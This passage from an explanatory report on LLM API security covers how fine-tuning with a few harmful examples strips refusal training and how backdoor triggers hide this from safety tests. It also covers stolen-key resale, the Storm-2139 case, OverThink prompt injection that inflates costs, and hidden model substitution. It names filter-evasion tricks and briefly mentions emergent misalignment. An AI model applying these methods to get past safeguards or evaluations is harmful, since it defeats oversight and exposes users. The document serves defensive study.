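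The strength of the guarantee also depends on the programming language. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which developers find familiar. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that some of Python's features make it hard to analyse a program before running it, and so to prove where its data can go. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, also controls the flow of information. Microsoft uses it alongside filters and methods of marking untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

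None of this stops a jailbreak, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. If the user is the attacker, the privileged model receives the harmful request directly, and only the model's refusal training and the provider's filters can block it.

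## What does a provider risk by letting customers fine-tune its models?

A customer who can fine-tune a model can weaken its refusal training, whereas someone using a jailbreak has to get past that training with every new request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the customer's own examples. Companies use it to teach a model a house style, a fixed output format or a narrow task such as sorting complaints.

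### How a fine-tuning job works

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes most of the process. A log that one customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows the order of the steps:

1. The customer prepares a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the reply the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
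2. The customer uploads the file and chooses a base model. The provider checks the file and may screen it for harmful content.
3. The provider's computers train the model, which took about 47 minutes in the log.
4. The provider tests the new model against its usage policies.
5. If the model passes, the customer can call it through the API. On Microsoft's service, for example, the customer can't download the model but has exclusive use of it.

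As in distillation, training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the example replies more likely. The customer influences how the parameters change without ever seeing them. If the furniture shop uploads 50 replies that all begin with an order number, the new model will tend to begin its replies that way too.

Fine-tuning gives customers more than black-box access, because it changes how the model responds to all their later requests. Stanford HAI (2024) therefore argues that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The provider of a closed model still has more control, because it runs the training, can inspect the data and can refuse to release the result.

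### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to clearly demonstrate the danger. They wrote a test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

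The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API and Meta's open Llama 2 on their own computers. They trained on either a few openly harmful examples that were not from the test or one of two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows the harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
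|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each set of training data came with its own system prompt. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increases.

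Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and as far as Qi and colleagues know, it didn't trigger any of OpenAI's checks. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, so the researchers concluded that safety training changes a model only superficially.

The weakened models also remained capable at ordinary tasks, whereas the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. The two papers tested different models, but fine-tuning may let an attacker make a model comply without making it less capable.

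The harmfulness rate doesn't distinguish an offensive joke from usable instructions for a serious crime. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much damage the answers could do. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so their figures describe OpenAI's protections in 2023.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to about 105 of the 330 requests received the most harmful grade, up from 18. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training that rewards only helpfulness may upset the balance between helping and refusing. Llama 2 generally became less safe when fine-tuning changed its parameters in larger steps.

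The loss was also uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than others. A customer who tests the new model only for hate speech could therefore miss most of the damage.

Researchers have shown that screening training examples one at a time is not enough to protect a model's safety training, because the harm can come from the examples' combined effect. Suppose the furniture shop uploads 500 chats in which the assistant always does what the shopper asks. Each chat is harmless, but the set contains no refusals, so training on it may make the model more compliant in general. The provider would usually have to train the model and test it to find out.

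Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites experiments in which models trained on mildly harmful material from one field, such as insecure code or bad advice, behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Insecure code presented as educational material did not have this effect, so a screener can't judge the risk from the code alone.

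### What each protection costs

Screening can still stop the crudest attacks. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 21 of the answers in Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, while their GPT-4 grader flagged all 100 examples. But stricter screening means inspecting data that customers may consider confidential, and it can block legitimate work. Ayala (2025) reports in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's service rejected her organisation's data for violent content. The organisation needed the data to train a classifier, and already had permission to change the filters on models it deployed.

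Providers can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to every customer's data. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Customer's data | No safety examples | Smallest number added | Largest number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10 added) | 23.0% (100 added) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250 added) | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

The safety examples helped both models, but neither became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. For Alpaca, adding 1,000 examples was no better than adding 250. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) adds that such methods need large, carefully prepared data sets and a lot of computation. They might also make the model worse at the customer's own task, which Qi and colleagues did not measure.

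Testing the fine-tuned model catches damage that no single training example reveals, but an attacker can hide that damage from the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger.

Safety tests can also reject honest customers' models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer whose model planned data analyses reports that a data set passed OpenAI's test but later failed it with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. In the log described earlier, the test kept breaking down, and the job failed even though training had finished. Failing the job in that case is stricter than what Azure's content filter does, which is to let a request through if the filter breaks down.

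Filters that run outside the model, on its prompts and replies, keep working after fine-tuning because the customer's data doesn't change them. They still have the false alarms and gaps described in the previous section. Fine-tuning could stop a probe like Anthropic's from working, because it changes the model's internal activations, which the probe reads. A provider would have to check that the probe still worked on each customised model.

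Restricting who can fine-tune, or which models they can use, is the surest protection, but it also takes a useful product away from honest customers.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft allow

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

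Existing custom models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a custom version of either made just before the platform closes would normally last little more than a week. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its schedule, so the closure is not evidence that it considered fine-tuning too dangerous.

Microsoft still sells fine-tuning, including for some OpenAI models. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, hundreds of whom used custom versions. The table compares the two companies' rules. The checks listed for Microsoft come from its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

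| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | No | Yes, for some models |
| Newest OpenAI models on offer | GPT-4.1 family, for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 family; GPT-5 in private preview |
| Check on training data | Moderation, in place by 2023 | Job fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity |
| Check on finished model | 13 categories, each with a pass mark | Simulated conversations covering violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm |
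| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks it and names the failed categories | Microsoft blocks it, names the failed categories and doesn't charge for training |

Microsoft's customers can't change the thresholds for these checks, even if they have their own content-filter settings, which explains Ayala's problem. Attackers can also learn from the named categories, as they can with Azure's prompt filter. Because Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, attackers can keep trying at little cost.

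A provider's choice of which models customers can fine-tune limits the damage. An attacker who removes the refusals from GPT-4.1 gets the abilities of GPT-4.1, not those of GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for open models such as Llama 3.3 70B, but anyone with suitable hardware can already fine-tune those without a provider's checks. A fine-tuning API therefore adds the most risk when the hosted model is much more capable than the best open models.

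### Can an automated auditor catch harmful jobs?

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's API to make eight harmful versions of GPT models, all of which got past the existing defences, and five versions from harmless data. They then gave an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could form a suspicion from the data, query both models to test it, and give the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

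Each model was audited 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often audits of harmful models raised an alarm, at two limits on false alarms.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, both models and a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

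The paper's main result is a detection rate of 56.2% (90 of 160 audits) at a 1% false positive rate. With only 100 audits of harmless models, that means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the same agent caught only 6.2%, so the main result depends heavily on a single audit. The 45.3% in the third row may be a better guide, although it is still based on just five harmless models.

As with the filters in the previous section, most alarms would be false. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an agent that performed as in the last cell of the table would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 honest jobs. Staff might be able to review that many, but the provider shouldn't close the flagged accounts automatically.

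*Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, assumes that the provider can't separate harmful examples from harmless ones in a customer's data. If that is right, the provider has to protect the model during or after training.

### Malicious and careless customers

Egler and colleagues found that the auditor gave high risk scores to some models fine-tuned on harmless data, partly because fine-tuning had accidentally weakened their safety training. These scores are false alarms if the provider is trying to detect malicious customers, but not if it is checking whether a model is safe to release.

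A malicious customer can design fine-tuning data to pass the provider's checks and usually wants the weakened model for their own use. A careless customer hides nothing, so an ordinary test is much more likely to reveal the problem, but the weakened model puts the customer's own users at risk. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a tutoring chatbot for schoolchildren and assumes that the original safety training still works. If the provider could show that company the failed tests and help it retrain the model, closing its account would be a poor response.

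It is less clear who would be legally responsible if such a chatbot harmed a pupil. *Surgery* places full responsibility for safety on the provider, which trains and hosts the model. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether anyone would be liable, and that the customer's fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm.

OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests in addition to its checks. The tutoring company could send the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, with the system prompt it will use with pupils. It should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, even if the new data contains only algebra lessons.

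## Can customers trust the bill and the model they are served?

A tutoring company may be served a different model from the one it tested, and its bill may not reflect what its own pupils ask. A thief can use the company's API key, a stranger can plant text that makes each answer cost more, and a provider or reseller can deliver less than the company paid for.

### The trade in stolen keys

On Azure, an API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, so nobody can realistically guess one. Thieves look for keys that developers wrote into their programs and then published by accident. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from the lawsuit described below, says that criminals built programs to search code collections for keys. They also steal keys from private systems they have broken into.

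The thief then checks that the key works. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that took keys from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' security alerts.

Criminals sell the access through a reverse proxy, a server that attaches a stolen key to each customer's request and forwards it to the provider. According to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, operators pool dozens or hundreds of keys so that no victim sees a suspicious jump in usage. One proxy held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. The customers include people who want forbidden images, people writing school essays and people in countries that ban ChatGPT. Distillers have used similar networks, though mostly with fraudulent accounts.

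Requests made with a stolen key carry valid credentials, so the provider's account monitoring attributes them to the victim. Attackers can also use the key to attack other people at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a tool that searches computers for security flaws. The buyer enters stolen keys, a budget and a list of targets.

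### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's key to generate sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Two months later it named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the group Storm-2139.

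Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that some members of the group wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the rest used them to make images. The users ran a program called de3u, which let them request pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing code. It sent each request through a proxy that used stolen keys. The group's software could also remove the data that marks a picture as AI-generated.

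De3u told users when Azure's content filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them find ways around it. When the filter blocked a celebrity's name, some users described the person's appearance instead. Others replaced letters with subscripts. Microsoft has since addressed both tricks.

The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members then began to blame each other, and some apparently sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. One tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but an anonymous accusation is poor evidence of the operation's size.

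Microsoft's account consists of allegations in a civil case. The company claimed a loss of at least $5,000, the threshold for this kind of claim under US computer-fraud law, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual cost. In its February 2025 filing, Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. By May, it said customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

### Bills of up to a million dollars

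Google's security researchers, including its Mandiant division, investigated several thefts of AI access in 2026. They found that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

In one case, a thief supplied keys to Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. The stolen keys were used for more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250 a month, so Google's researchers infer that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, since a reseller could also save money by serving a cheaper model, but the researchers also traced stolen keys to the service, which is much stronger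 evidence.

Companies that don't use AI can also receive these bills. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attacker used stolen credentials to turn on AI services that had been switched off. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a similar case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The provider at first blocked the attacker from using the models, so the attacker obtained wider permissions and completed the steps required for access. The account then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed it down.

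Small customers may suffer more from a smaller theft. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* cites a Reddit user who claimed that a stolen key had cost $82,314 in two days, or about 38 years of the user's normal spending of $180 a month. Nobody has confirmed this claim. Google and CrowdStrike have better evidence for their cases, but security companies tend to hear about the worst thefts, so a typical loss is probably smaller.

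Resale is also becoming more organised. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in which one party searches the internet for unprotected AI services, another tests them, and a marketplace sells access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, some of them from a separate campaign.

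### Text that makes answers expensive

An attacker can run up a customer's bill without the customer's API key. Providers charge by the token, so longer answers cost more. The furniture shop pays for every answer its assistant gives, including long ones prompted by an attacker.

Zhou and colleagues describe several ways to lengthen an answer. Some prompts make the model repeat itself or go into unnecessary detail. Others, called Engorgio prompts, make the model less likely to produce the token that ends a reply, so it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

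In the OverThink attack, an attacker plants a difficult but irrelevant reasoning problem in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model works on it before answering the user's question. This is a form of prompt injection, so the attacker doesn't have to use the assistant. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack slowed reasoning models by up to 18 times on the FreshQA question set and up to 46 times on SQuAD, while the answers stayed the same.

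Suppose a question normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens, the price is $20 per million tokens, and token use rises as much as the response time.

| | Reasoning tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 1,000 | 2 cents |
| 18 times as many | 18,000 | 36 cents |
| 46 times as many | 46,000 | 92 cents |

If the shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, its reasoning normally costs $200. If 1% of those questions lead it to a page with planted text, the worst case in the table raises the daily cost to $290. The 18 and 46 are the largest slowdowns reported, so most planted pages would probably add less to the bill.

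The shop might not notice the attack, because shoppers still get correct answers. An output filter has nothing to block. A system like CaMeL could prevent the planted text from changing what the assistant does, but the model that reads the page could still spend thousands of tokens on the problem.

CrowdStrike calls deliberately increasing a victim's bill "cost harvesting". Shivam reports that the company ranks it as the most common harmful outcome in one standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But a ranking doesn't show how many cases there were, and thieves who resell access also increase the bill, whether or not they mean to.

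### Caps, limits and narrower keys

Rate limits cap spending, but often at a high level. In OpenAI's example, an account could use 150,000 tokens a minute. At $20 per million tokens, that is $3 a minute, or $4,320 a day.

A spending cap puts a lower limit on the bill by stopping the service once charges reach a chosen amount. It has to act quickly, because if a thief is spending $100,000 a day, each hour's delay in updating the total costs about $4,200. A cap also lets an attacker shut down the shop's assistant for the rest of the day by using up the daily budget. The shop can make this harder by having its own program limit how much each shopper can use the assistant.

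An output limit caps the cost of a single answer. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the most expensive question in the table would cost 10 cents instead of 92. But if the limit includes reasoning tokens, the model may reach it before it starts to answer. The shop would then pay 10 cents without getting an answer, and legitimate questions that need long reasoning would fail too.

Scoped keys limit what a thief can do. A key for the shop's assistant might work with only one model and have no access to stored files. Wider access can put more than the bill at risk. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson used stolen credentials to download private datasets and models. The employee accounts that manage cloud services need similar limits, because several of the victims Mandiant described lost money after an attacker turned on a service they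 weren't using.

Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly and to check code for keys before publishing it. For live services, it recommends switching from keys to its identity system, which gives each user or program its own permissions. This avoids leaving a permanent key in source code but doesn't stop every theft, since attackers in the 2026 cases also stole active login sessions. Providers can also search for leaked keys themselves. Google now tries to block leaked keys used to access its Gemini models.

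### Is it the model the customer paid for?

Customers usually cannot see which model answered a request. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at four. The quantized model needs fewer chips and often gives similar answers, though they are sometimes worse.

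Zhou and colleagues express their goal of service integrity as two conditions, which must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

amount billed for x = published price of the tokens actually used

M(x) is the probability distribution over the promised model's replies to x, and S(x) is the distribution for the model the provider actually runs. Replies include any hidden reasoning. D measures the difference between the two distributions, and ε is a small allowance for harmless variation. A secretly substituted model breaks the first condition, and a false token count breaks the second.

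Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the first condition on nine commercial providers of Llama models, whose parameters Meta publishes. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each consisting of one model at one provider, and report that 11 gave a different range of answers from Meta's own version.

The researchers used a two-sample test, which compares a batch of answers from the API with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. A customer might, for example, ask both the API and the trusted copy to name a tree, repeating the request ten times with each.

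| Answer | Trusted copy | API |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 6 | 3 |
| Pine | 3 | 3 |
| Elm | 1 | 4 |

The test scores the difference in much the same way as the extraction detector by Liu, Guo and Dong. If identical answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, the average similarity is 0.46 within the copy's answers, 0.34 within the API's and 0.31 between the two sets. The first two averages include each answer's match with itself. The score is 0.46 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.18.

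The score from one prompt is very weak evidence of a difference, because two batches of ten answers from the same model would score about 0.13 on average by chance. The customer therefore has to combine the results of many prompts. Gao and colleagues used a similarity measure suited to longer text and collected an average of ten answers per prompt.

The test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, so the test missed a typical alteration about 23% of the time. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may therefore have differed too. The test can also raise false alarms. At a common false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail.

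### Why a difference need not mean fraud

Eleven failures are too many to explain by chance at that rate, but the test can't show what caused them. Different chips and ways of batching requests change the rounding in a model's calculations, which can occasionally change a token. A provider might also have told customers about its quantization, used different default settings or made a mistake when installing the model. A customer who finds a difference has good reason to ask for an explanation, but not to accuse the provider of cheating. The tests date from mid-2024, so they don't show what the providers serve now.

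Resellers can also substitute a different model. Help Net Security reports that one reseller, CloseRouter, advertised a GLM model at 5.3 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 through the official API. GLM's parameters are public, so a reseller can host the model without using stolen keys. Buyers can't tell from the price whether the reseller is hosting the model efficiently, using stolen access or serving a worse model.

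A reseller can also make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. If it swaps one request in five, the real difference in the score shrinks to a twenty-fifth of what it would be if every request were swapped. If it recognises the auditor's prompts, it can send just those to the correct model. Cai and colleagues (2025) studied dishonest providers and, according to Zhou and colleagues, found that tests based on answers need many queries. Tests based on log-probabilities run into the harmless rounding differences described above.

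A customer using a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with. They can save the API's answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts later. This may reveal that the model has changed, but not whether the first answers came from the promised model.

### Counting tokens that nobody can see

Most of the bill often comes from hidden reasoning tokens, which customers can't count. Sun and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and colleagues, point out that these tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

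Suppose a reply has 200 visible tokens and 2,000 hidden ones, all billed at $20 per million. The correct price is 4.4 cents. A provider that overstated the hidden tokens by 20% would add 0.8 cents, which no customer would notice on one request. Over a million requests, it would add $8,000 to a bill of $44,000.

A provider could also make the model reason for longer than necessary and still report the token count accurately. If the number of hidden tokens suddenly rises, the customer can't tell whether the provider has updated the model, someone has planted an OverThink problem or the count is wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that customers have no means of checking, which isn't evidence that providers do miscount.

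CoIn, a system for auditing hidden tokens, would let customers check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading the reasoning. The provider calculates a fingerprint for each hidden token and combines them into a hash tree, which produces one short code that depends on every token. The provider can't add or remove tokens later without changing this code. An auditor can then check parts of the token list. CoIn also tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question, to catch a provider that pads the count with filler.

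Zhou and colleagues report that CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated token counts in its developers' tests. The system works only if the provider takes part, and it can't show that the promised model generated the tokens.

### Identifying a model in eight exchanges

LLMmap identifies which model an application uses by sending it carefully chosen questions and analysing the answers. The LLMmap paper reports that the tool distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. LLMmap worked even when the application added a system prompt or retrieved documents that the tester couldn't see.

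An attacker who knows which model version a service runs can choose a jailbreak that works on it, and a customer can use the same information to check what a reseller is serving. Unlike Gao and colleagues' test, LLMmap doesn't need a copy of the model's parameters, so it also works on closed models. A provider that made its models harder to identify would hinder both attackers and customers.

An accuracy of 95% is enough for an attacker, who loses little by guessing wrong. But an auditor who checked 200 honest endpoints could misidentify up to ten of them, so each apparent substitution needs a second test. The result also covers only telling one version from another, so it isn't evidence that LLMmap would notice a quantized copy of the right model.

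### What attestation and proofs would establish

A provider that wants to prove its honesty could run the model in a sealed part of the hardware and use remote attestation. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement, which the customer compares with the version the provider has published. If the statement covers the model's parameters and the program that counts tokens, the customer can check both. Such hardware slows a language model only slightly, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found leaks in such hardware.

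A zero-knowledge proof requires less trust. The provider publishes a code that commits it to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those parameters produced the answer from the customer's prompt. Someone still has to confirm that the committed parameters belong to the advertised model.

The main drawback of such proofs is that they are slow to produce. zkLLM, which supports models with up to 13 billion parameters, takes up to 15 minutes per proof. At that speed, proving 1,000 answers a day would require more than ten machines running around the clock.

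TOPLOC takes less computation than a proof but gives statistical evidence instead. The provider sends a compact summary of the model's intermediate calculations, and a verifier checks whether it fits the promised model, prompt and numerical precision. Small rounding differences don't cause the check to fail.

Customers can't adopt any of these methods alone, because they can't switch on a security feature in the provider's chips or prove anything about parameters and calculations they never see. Of the 20 defences against dishonest providers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers can use only six without the provider's help. Five of those disguise private information in prompts, which doesn't verify the model or the bill, and the sixth is Gao and colleagues' test.

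Standards and regulations don't help customers much either. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of them, including the EU's AI Act, and none requires providers to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used. A bank or government department might be able to demand attestation in its contract, but the furniture shop would have to find a provider that already offers it.
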